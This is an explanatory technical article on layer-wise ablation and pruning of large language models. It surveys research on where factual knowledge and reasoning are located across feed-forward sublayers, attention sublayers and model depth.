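# Layer-wise ablation of large language models as a way to locate knowledge and reasoning

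## How a layer is removed or damaged, and how the harm is measured

Layer-wise ablation is a method for studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher deletes or damages one layer of a trained model, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures which abilities suffer. Researchers hope to learn where in the model facts are stored and where reasoning happens. For example, if a model loses facts but can still do arithmetic after a layer is removed, they want to know whether the facts were stored in that layer. The answer matters to engineers who shrink models to make them cheaper to run, and to researchers who want to correct one wrong fact without retraining the whole model.

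Such experiments need access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so researchers use open models rather than the strongest commercial ones. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) used models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) used five smaller models, with about 1 billion weights and 16 or 26 layers each.

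### What a layer does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer in turn revises these vectors, and researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

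Each layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) describes both concisely. In the attention sublayer, three matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the sublayer averages the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the token's query. A fourth matrix transforms this average, and the sublayer adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward sublayer (also called the FFN or the MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Llama and Qwen models have three feed-forward matrices, called gate, up and down, so each of their layers has seven matrices in all.

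In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", the model has to predict "Paris" from the position of the last word. Only attention can bring information about "Eiffel" to that position. A feed-forward sublayer can transform only the information already there.

Both sublayers add to the stream and never overwrite it. Gromov and colleagues write the whole layer as one update:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ), θ(ℓ))

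Here x(ℓ) is the vector that enters layer ℓ, θ(ℓ) stands for that layer's weights, and f is whatever the two sublayers compute together. Unrolled over all L layers, the update becomes a sum:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0), θ(0)) + f(x(1), θ(1)) + … + f(x(L−1), θ(L−1))

Every term in this sum is a vector of the same length, so any layer can take the output of any other as its input, and the model still runs with a layer missing. In code, removing a layer means deleting an item from a list.

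### What deletion does to the layers that remain

With 80 terms in the sum, the loss of one ought to be hard to notice. The trouble, as Gromov and colleagues explain, is that the terms depend on each other, because each layer takes as its input the sum of everything before it. If a researcher deletes layer ℓ−1, the next layer computes

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ−1) + f(x(ℓ−1), θ(ℓ))

and so applies its old weights to a vector from one step earlier.

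A toy model shows how much this can matter. It has three layers, and its vectors have two numbers. It receives only prompt A, which starts as (1, 0), and prompt B, which starts as (2, 0). Its answer is the first number after the third layer. The first layer adds a copy of the first number to the second number. The second layer always adds 4 to the second number. The third layer subtracts 4 from the second number, multiplies the result by the first number, and adds the product to the first number.

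| | A, intact | A, second layer deleted | B, intact | B, second layer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| After first layer | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| After second layer | (1, 5) | – | (2, 6) | – |
| After third layer | (2, 5) | (−2, 1) | (6, 6) | (−2, 2) |

The intact model answers 2 to A and 6 to B. Without its second layer, it answers −2 to both. In training, the second number the third layer received was always 5 or 6. Now it is 1 or 2, and the third layer's rule gives nonsense for those values. If the third layer had kept adding what it added before, the deletion would have taken (0, 4) out of the sum and both answers would have survived. The second layer added the same thing for both prompts, so it held nothing that distinguishes A from B, yet the model can't distinguish them without it.

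Deleting a layer often does less damage in real models. If a layer changes its input only slightly, the next layer receives nearly the same input without it, so Gromov and colleagues expect deleting it to do little damage.

### The interventions

Layer pruning deletes whole layers and joins up the remaining ones. To choose a block of n layers, Gromov and colleagues compare the last token's vector on entry to the block with the same vector on exit, and measure the angle between the two:

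d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of the two vectors)

An angular distance of 0 means the same direction, and 0.5 means a right angle. Gromov and colleagues average this distance over many texts and delete the block of layers where it is smallest. They can then apply healing, a brief period of further training meant to repair the join between the remaining layers, for which they used 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. Healing changes the remaining weights, so a score taken afterwards measures a slightly different model. Gromov and colleagues argue that healing does not simply reteach the lost facts, based on a comparison on Llama-2-70B. Removing the deepest layers except the last one gave poor results before healing, but after healing it did about as well as removing the carefully chosen block. This fits a repaired join better than new learning, though the evidence is indirect.

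Zeroing a layer's weights has nearly the same effect as deleting the layer, because a zeroed layer adds nothing to the residual stream passing through it. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all seven weight matrices and the biases of one layer to zero, and repeated this for every layer in turn. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe zero ablation as removing the layer. They also ablated the attention or feed-forward sublayer alone, leaving the other working.

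A transformer has no neutral value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, so every ablation has to replace the output with something. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines three common replacements. Let A(x) be a component's output on prompt x, and let X′ be a prompt drawn at random, independently of x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the expected value of A(X′), which is the component's average output across prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with A(X′), the output on the randomly drawn prompt. None of these replacements carries any information about x. Li and Janson add a variant, optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least harm.

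According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only what varies from prompt to prompt and preserve whatever the component contributes every time. In the toy model, the second layer's average output is (0, 4), so mean ablation would do no harm, whereas deleting the layer broke the model. Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later layers rely on, or insert false information that disrupts them, and the measured damage depends heavily on how much of each it does.

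Other interventions leave the layer running in a degraded form. One method sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest, on the theory that they matter least. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) zeroed the smallest 10 to 90 percent of weights in all attention sublayers, all feed-forward sublayers, or both. It contrasts this with structured pruning, which removes whole groups of weights, such as a neuron with all its connections. Roll and colleagues instead chose weights at random, zeroing 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a single matrix in a single layer. The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable, because removing the smallest weights is meant to limit the damage and removing random ones is not.

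Rank reduction replaces a weight matrix by a simpler approximation. Any matrix W splits into a sum of elementary pieces, ordered by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on decrease along the sum, and the vectors u and v give each piece its direction. Rank reduction keeps the first r pieces and discards the rest. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, keeping 1 percent leaves 40 of the 4,000 pieces. Sharma and colleagues specify each intervention by the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction they keep. The reduced matrix retains the original's broad behaviour, and some of their reductions raised a model's accuracy.

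Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Namburi and colleagues give the usual formula, in which a weight r becomes the integer

Q(r) = Int(r/S) − Z, with S = (β − α)/(2ᵇ − 1)

where α and β bound the range of values, b is the number of bits, and Z is a fixed offset. For weights between −1 and 1, the step S is about 0.008 at 8 bits and about 0.13 at 4 bits. Rounding to the nearest step moves each weight by at most half of that. Quantization therefore keeps every connection and adds a small error to all of them, which makes it a poor stand-in for removal, even though both appear in the literature on what compression does to knowledge.

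### The tests

Fact recall means answering from what the model learned in training, with no supporting text in the prompt. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, which tests recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ____". Petroni and colleagues count a fact as known if the model can predict the missing word, and they score the model by how high it ranks the right word in a vocabulary of about 21,000. They regard the result as a lower bound, because a model that misses a fact under one wording sometimes recalls it under another. For the same reason, a damaged model that fails on one wording may still know the fact.

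Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* to test reading. It contains 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents per question. Researchers later removed the documents to test fact recall instead. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls this closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question and has to draw on its weights.

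*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25 percent. The test is meant to require both wide knowledge and problem solving, so a drop in score does not show which of the two was damaged.

GSM8K is the standard test for arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) presents its 8,500 school problems, which take two to eight steps. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 96 / 16 = 6 cookies. The steps are easy, but a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If a damaged model gets 90 percent of steps right and its mistakes are independent, it will solve about 81 percent of two-step problems but only 43 percent of eight-step ones. A steep fall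 in GSM8K scores can therefore come from mild damage. The problems also require some factual knowledge, such as how many items are in a dozen or, in an example from the paper, how many days are in a week.

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. In the example from *HellaSwag* (2019), a woman is chasing a dog to give it a bath, and in the right ending she gets the dog wet before it runs away again. It is less clear what HellaSwag measures than what the other tests measure. Gromov and colleagues class it as a reasoning task, while Song, Wang and colleagues class it as a knowledge task in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025). *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) questions whether it properly tests common sense, because some items make little sense and a model may be able to pick the right ending without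 using the scene.

### Two ways of scoring

The same question can yield two different marks. Likelihood scoring goes by which of several given answers the model rates most probable. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, spell out the procedure. One appends a candidate answer y to the question x, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it:

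log P(y|x) = log p(y₀|x) + log p(y₁|x, y₀) + …

The evaluator repeats this for every option and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some evaluators divide the total by the option's length.

In generation scoring, the model writes an answer token by token until it reaches a stopping point. A script then extracts the answer from the text and compares it with the correct one. This is closer to how people use a model, but Biderman and colleagues warn that it can count a badly formatted answer as a wrong one. Researchers normally score GSM8K this way because models do much better when they write out their steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion weights to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent.

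After ablation, a model can be right under likelihood scoring but wrong under generation scoring. For example, it might give the correct option a probability of 0.02, each wrong option 0.01, and some meaningless word 0.5. The correct option is more probable than the wrong ones, but the model generates the meaningless word first. Song and colleagues found that the choice of scoring method changes which layers appear to matter.

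The harm is the difference between the damaged model's score and the intact model's, whichever score a study uses. A layer is critical for a task if removing only that layer makes performance on the task collapse.

### From damage to location

Using such a measurement to infer where knowledge is stored requires several premises. Let C be the component a researcher removes and T the task on which the model then does worse.

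1. Removing C harms T, while other tasks hold up.
2. The lower score on T reflects the loss of the ability in question, such as fact recall, and not of something incidental such as the answer format.
3. The loss comes from the absence of what C contributed, and not from the unfamiliar inputs that the remaining layers now receive.
4. What C contributed was the stored content, and not a service that the model needs in order to use content stored elsewhere.
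5. Therefore C stores what T needs.

An ablation experiment establishes the first premise, but the others need separate support. The toy model shows that the third can be false even when the first appears to hold perfectly. The fourth can also be false, just as burning a library's catalogue would stop people from finding books that are still on the shelves. Nepal and colleagues move quickly from the contrast between large drops in mathematics and small drops in fact recall to the suggestion that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers, which ablation can identify.

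Conversely, if removing a layer leaves the score intact, Gromov and colleagues infer that the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge that the questions require. The layer could still hold a copy of knowledge that is also stored elsewhere, so claiming that it holds none would require ruling out such copies.

Researchers have read the results in four ways:

- Feed-forward sublayers store facts, which attention sublayers then carry to the place where the model forms its answer; Sharma and colleagues trace this account to work from 2021 and 2022.
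- Early layers hold knowledge and deep layers reason, as Gromov and colleagues tentatively conclude.
- A few critical layers carry mathematical reasoning while facts are spread out over the whole depth, which is how Nepal and colleagues' results look.
- Damage does not reveal location at all, a position that Roll and colleagues approach when they treat a damaged model's failures as a stress test and not as a sign of what the component normally does.

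## The view that feed-forward sublayers store facts

The feed-forward sublayers are a natural place to look for a model's facts because they hold most of its weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that a typical feed-forward sublayer has 8d² weights and a typical attention sublayer has 4d², where d is the length of each token's vector. The paper also describes how a feed-forward sublayer could work as a memory, and much of the later research on where models keep facts starts from that description.

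### A feed-forward sublayer as a memory

Leaving out minor terms, a feed-forward sublayer computes

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is a token's vector, K and V are the sublayer's two matrices, and f is often ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. Geva and colleagues call each row of K a key and the matching row of V a value. (The attention sublayer has its own, separate keys and values.) One key and its value make up a neuron. Written out neuron by neuron, the formula becomes

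FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The product x · kᵢ measures how well the token's vector matches key i. The better the match, the more of value i the sublayer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the stream has four numbers. The first is high when the text is about the Eiffel Tower, and the second when it is about the Colosseum. The third raises the probability of "Paris", and the fourth that of "Rome". The sublayer has two neurons:

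k₁ = (2, −1, 0, 0), v₁ = (0, 0, 3, 0)

k₂ = (−1, 2, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 0, 0, 3)

For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the sublayer's input is x = (1, 0, 0, 0). It scores 2 on the first key and −1 on the second, which ReLU changes to 0. The sublayer's output is 2v₁ + 0v₂ = (0, 0, 6, 0), so the stream becomes (1, 0, 6, 0) and the model outputs "Paris". For the Colosseum, the input is x = (0, 1, 0, 0) and the output is (0, 0, 0, 6).

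If a researcher switches off the first neuron, the model can no longer output the Eiffel Tower's location but can still output the Colosseum's. If the researcher instead changes v₁ to (0, 0, 0, 3), the model outputs Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Damaging neurons in a sublayer like this would show exactly where each fact is stored. With the original values, a prompt about both buildings, x = (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 1 on each key and produces a blend of the two locations, (0, 0, 3, 3).

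To test whether real neurons behave this way, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text. Each feed-forward sublayer had 4,096 neurons. The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer, found the 25 training passages that best matched each neuron's key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial. For example, one key in layer 1 matched passages that end in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 the patterns had more to do with meaning, and one key in layer 16 matched passages about television shows.

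The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the passage that best matched the key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, perhaps because those layers encode words differently from the final layer, which would make the conversion misleading. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5 percent. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, so some values clearly do predict what follows their key's pattern, but most neurons showed no such link in this test.

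A sublayer's output usually blends many neurons, as it did for the two buildings. A typical prompt activated 10 to 50 percent of the neurons in a sublayer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the sublayer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

Later work supports the view that these neurons are interpretable. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, compares them with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's internal vectors into meaningful features. But a neuron can be easy to interpret without storing a fact. A key that responds to passages ending in "substitutes" captures a pattern in text, and other experiments are needed to show that the same sublayers store facts about the world.

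### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation from 0 to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer:

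score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is αw̄. Some high-scoring neurons might respond to a phrase rather than the fact, so Dai and colleagues tested about nine wordings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them.

Dai and colleagues selected about four knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the topmost layers. This number reflects their cut-off, which they adjusted until the average fell between two and five. Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 percent. Switching off neurons chosen simply for being highly active lowered it by only 1.5 percent. Facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no knowledge neurons.

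A 29 percent drop is large for four of BERT's almost 37,000 feed-forward neurons, but it only lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Either the model has other copies of the fact, or these neurons hold only part of it. Dai and colleagues also searched only the feed-forward sublayers, so they could not have found facts stored elsewhere. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends their approach to models that process images as well as text.

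### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared feed-forward and attention sublayers directly. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights and, unlike BERT, predicts text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, corrupts a prompt and restores single internal states to see which ones bring the answer back. It takes three runs:

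1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its internal vectors. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the correct next word (here "Seattle") had an average probability of 27.0 percent.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The average probability of the correct word fell to 8.5 percent.
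3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. The rise in the probability of the correct word measures how much that vector matters.

Restoring a late-layer vector at the end of the prompt brings the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there. Meng and colleagues also found a large effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had taken away.

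They then restored the outputs of only the feed-forward sublayers or only the attention sublayers. At the last token of the subject, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points, while the attention effect was only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and restoring its outputs around layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. GPT-J, with 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, with 44, showed a similar pattern, although attention in their first layers seemed to play a larger part.

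Meng and colleagues strengthened the case for the feed-forward sublayers with a further test. They again restored a clean vector at the last subject token, but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped. The clean vector had evidently been useful because feed-forward sublayers in higher layers could process it. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not have this effect.

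The trace points to a range of layers rather than a single layer that holds the fact. Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once to get the effects of 6.6 and 1.6 points. When they restored a single sublayer, the effect was generally negligible. The decisive token also varies. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word of the name.

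Meng and colleagues also tried writing facts into the model. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward sublayer as a table of keys and values and edited it so that a subject's key retrieved a new value, much like the toy example that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. After they edited one sublayer, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96 percent of reworded prompts. It still gave the correct answer the higher probability on 75 percent of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78 percent before the edit.

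### Recall in three steps

Other researchers soon found that they could also change a fact by editing layers that tracing had not picked out. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took this as a sign that researchers poorly understood how a model arrives at a factual answer. They set out to follow the whole process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

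The process begins at the subject's last token, whose vector gathers information about the subject from layer to layer. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the vector into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

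To find out where these words came from, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of one type of sublayer to zero at that token, for ten layers in a row. Removing the early feed-forward outputs cut the share of related words by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent.

Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", has to reach the last token of the prompt. Only attention can move it there, so Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to particular words, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject cut the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60 percent, at higher layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject does.

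Finally, attention sublayers in the upper layers extract the attribute that completes the prompt. For 68 percent of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention sublayer's output at the last token. The figure for feed-forward sublayers was 31 percent. In the subject's own vector, the right word ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy a finished answer.

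On this account, the feed-forward sublayers supply many things associated with Beats Music rather than looking up its owner, and attention selects the one that fits the question. This would explain why both types of sublayer show up in causal tracing, at different tokens and depths. However, Geva and colleagues also found signs that attention weights hold some facts themselves.

However, the 88 percent comes from a loose measure that counts associated words whether or not they amount to a fact. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

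Researchers also disagree somewhat about depth. Dai and colleagues found their neurons near the top of BERT, Meng and colleagues found the strongest feed-forward effects in the middle of GPT-2 XL, and Geva and colleagues (2023) stress the early layers. These teams examined different tokens as well as different models. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while the other two teams found the feed-forward effects at the subject. Neurons that help produce an answer may well be in higher layers than neurons that retrieve information about a subject.

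### Pruning one type of sublayer

The experiments described so far changed the model's internal vectors while it processed a prompt, or rewrote one fact at a time. After pruning, by contrast, researchers can test the same model on thousands of questions. If the feed-forward sublayers store facts, pruning them should harm fact recall more than pruning the attention sublayers does.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, first pruned both types together in four models with 13 to 33 billion weights. Their method removes the weights that affect each layer's output least, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Allowing a loss of 5 percent of the original accuracy, they could remove up to 30 percent of the weights when the models answered TriviaQA questions without documents, and up to 50 percent when the prompt contained the evidence needed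 to answer.

The models could lose even more of their weights, 60 percent, and still learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt. In this test, the prompt contains 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label, and the model has to label a new set of numbers. The task requires almost no knowledge of the world. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more weights to store more facts, but may need only a small set of weights to learn from examples.

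They then pruned the feed-forward and attention sublayers of LLaMA-13B separately. With 60 percent of the weights removed, feed-forward pruning lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14 percent more than attention pruning did. The two types of sublayer appeared equally important on the labelling task.

The labelling task serves as a control. If feed-forward pruning did more damage of every kind, it should also hurt labelling more than attention pruning does. But the 60 percent is a share of each type's own weights, and feed-forward sublayers typically have about twice as many weights as attention sublayers, so Jin and colleagues removed roughly twice as many weights when pruning feed-forward sublayers. Since the labelling task withstands a great deal of pruning, it may not have shown the extra damage. Removing equal numbers of weights would have made a fairer comparison. The result also comes from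 a single model.

### Narrower feed-forward sublayers in Llama-3.2

Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, narrowed the feed-forward sublayers of Llama-3.2 models with about 1 and 3 billion weights and left attention unchanged. Each neuron in these sublayers has two sets of incoming weights, one in the gate matrix and one in the up matrix. Martra subtracted the smallest weight in each set from the largest, added the two results, and deleted the neurons with the lowest totals. Every layer lost the same share of neurons, so the experiment concerns the type of sublayer, not its depth.

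The table compares the intact models with versions whose feed-forward sublayers are 2.4 times as wide as the residual stream. Reaching that width meant deleting 40 percent of the neurons in the smaller model and 10 percent in the larger one. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Score in percent | 1B, intact | 1B, 40% deleted | 3B, intact | 3B, 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.1 | 26.9 | 56.1 | 43.3 |
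| GSM8K | 6.6 | 2.1 | 26.8 | 14.2 |
| IFEval | 10.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 13.1 |

Martra suggests that neurons with a small spread of weights mainly store and retrieve facts, while those with a large spread support instruction following. The best evidence for this is that deleting a tenth of the larger model's feed-forward neurons lowered its MMLU score by 13 points. The smaller model's score started too close to the 25 percent expected from guessing to provide much evidence.

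The GSM8K arithmetic scores fit the explanation less well. The larger model lost almost half its score on GSM8K but less than a quarter of its score on MMLU. Martra classifies GSM8K as a task that depends on knowledge, whereas other researchers use it to measure reasoning. By their classification, narrowing the feed-forward sublayers harmed reasoning at least as much as knowledge.

The gains in following instructions are also fragile. They started from scores of about 10 percent, in models not trained to follow instructions. When Martra tested a version of the smaller model that had this training, deleting 40 percent of the neurons cut its IFEval score from 36.4 to 14.6 percent. The results also depend on how the neurons are chosen. With three other selection rules, the smaller model collapsed after losing only 10 percent of its neurons. Because Martra never pruned attention, the results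 can't show whether knowledge depends more on feed-forward sublayers than on attention.

### Sublayers built to store facts

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built feed-forward sublayers to store facts they had chosen. In their setting, a fact links a key vector, which represents a question, to a value vector, which represents the answer. The sublayer stores the fact if its output for that key matches the right value better than any other value.

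Any system that stores facts needs a minimum number of bits. With F facts and F possible answers, specifying one answer takes log₂F bits, so the whole set takes F · log₂F bits. A million facts need about 20 bits each, or 20 million bits in all. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log F.

Garcia and colleagues found a formula for the weights that reaches this rate. Their sublayer computes

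MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where A and G are random matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They compute B directly from the facts, without training, in such a way that the output is a weighted sum of all the stored values:

MLP(x) = s(k₁, x)v₁ + s(k₂, x)v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is the right answer for key kᵢ, and s measures the similarity between a stored key and the input. When the input is k₁, the first weight is close to 1 and the others are small. The small ones still add up to interference, which grows with the number of facts. Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer beats its closest rival by at least

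1 − C · √(F log F / (m · d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the length of the vectors, and C is a constant. The sublayer's number of weights is proportional to m · d. To keep the lead above zero, it is enough for the number of weights to grow in proportion to F log F, which matches the limit. This result assumes that the keys and values point evenly in all directions. If they cluster, as they do in real language models, the sublayer needs more weights.

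Garcia and colleagues also put such sublayers into small single-layer transformers. Attention mixes other words from the prompt into the key, which makes it slightly inaccurate, so a tiny lead is not enough. If the lead is large enough and the noise from attention is limited, the whole layer still stores facts at the optimal rate.

According to Garcia and colleagues, storing one fact per neuron, as in the toy example, wastes capacity, and measurements suggest that real language models store facts at close to the optimal rate. If so, most facts are probably spread over many neurons, each of which takes part in many facts. Deleting a few neurons would then weaken many facts slightly but seldom erase one cleanly, which may be why Dai and colleagues could only partly suppress a fact.

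The construction proves that feed-forward sublayers can store facts efficiently, but not that they do so in a trained language model. Garcia and colleagues put the facts into the sublayer, froze it, and trained the rest of the transformer around it, so they knew in advance where the facts were. Ordinary training adjusts every weight at once, and the proof does not rule out that it stores some of the facts in attention. Garcia and colleagues leave the extension to pretrained models for future work.

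## The view that early layers hold knowledge and deep layers reason

Every layer has a feed-forward sublayer, so even if these sublayers store a model's facts, the facts could be at any depth. Gromov and colleagues deleted whole layers and found that several models could lose many of their deeper layers and still do almost as well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. But Llama-2-70B's scores on school arithmetic problems began to fall with the first deletions. They tentatively suggest that early layers hold knowledge and deep layers reason. They released the work in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

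### Choosing which layers to delete

Gromov and colleagues expected deep layers to be safer to delete because a deletion disturbs the layers after it, and deep layers have fewer of these. They chose each block to delete by the angular distance between the vector that enters it and the vector that leaves it. They measured this distance at the last token of a text, because only that token can draw on the whole text. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports that most intermediate layers have a cosine similarity above 0.9 between input and output. A similarity of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees, or an angular distance of 0.14. In Llama-2-7B, even runs of several layers had a similarity above 0.8, or a distance below about 0.2.

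Gromov and colleagues deleted the block with the smallest distance, then healed the model with QLoRA, a training method that needs little memory. QLoRA stores the existing weights with 4 bits each and freezes them. It then adds a correction BA to a frozen matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices, and trains only B and A. Their narrow dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Gromov and colleagues corrected only the feed-forward matrices and trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

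In most models, the smallest distances were among the deeper layers, but blocks that included the final layer had distances close to the largest, so the final layer has to stay. The Qwen models also had some blocks of very similar layers near the input. On Llama-2-7B, deleting the block with the smallest distance preserved MMLU scores clearly better than deleting early layers or random ones.

### Where MMLU scores collapse

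As Gromov and colleagues deleted more layers, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The point at which scores dropped differed widely between model families.

| Models | Layers when intact | Share deleted at the collapse | Layers deleted, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22, 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
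| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen (7B, 14B) | 32, 40 | 20% | 6, 8 |

If early layers hold the knowledge, "early" would have to mean roughly the first half of a Llama-2 model but a much larger part of Phi-2. The Qwen figure is harder to interpret because the similar blocks near the input may have led the procedure to delete some early layers.

Gromov and colleagues interpret the collapse as the point where the model loses essential knowledge. But a drop to chance means that the model loses its advantage over guessing in all 57 subjects within a narrow range of deletions. It may instead have lost an ability that every answer requires, such as matching an option to its letter.

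Gromov and colleagues also measured next-token loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the word that comes next, and the results support the same conclusion. Without healing, the loss jumped at about the same point as the MMLU collapse. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily through that point, so a model could still predict ordinary web text fairly well when it could no longer answer MMLU questions. They do not settle on an explanation.

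### From the curves to a division of labour

The steady rise in loss shows that the deeper layers contribute something. Gromov and colleagues considered whether these layers might be needed for reasoning, or whenever a model writes many tokens before its answer, since small errors can then build up. To separate these two explanations, they tested pruned versions of Llama-2-70B on two kinds of task, with and without written-out steps.

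| | Model answers directly | Model writes out steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as knowledge | MMLU: flat, then collapse | MMLU with a chain of thought: flat at first |
| Classed as reasoning | HellaSwag: falls with any pruning | GSM8K: falls with any pruning |

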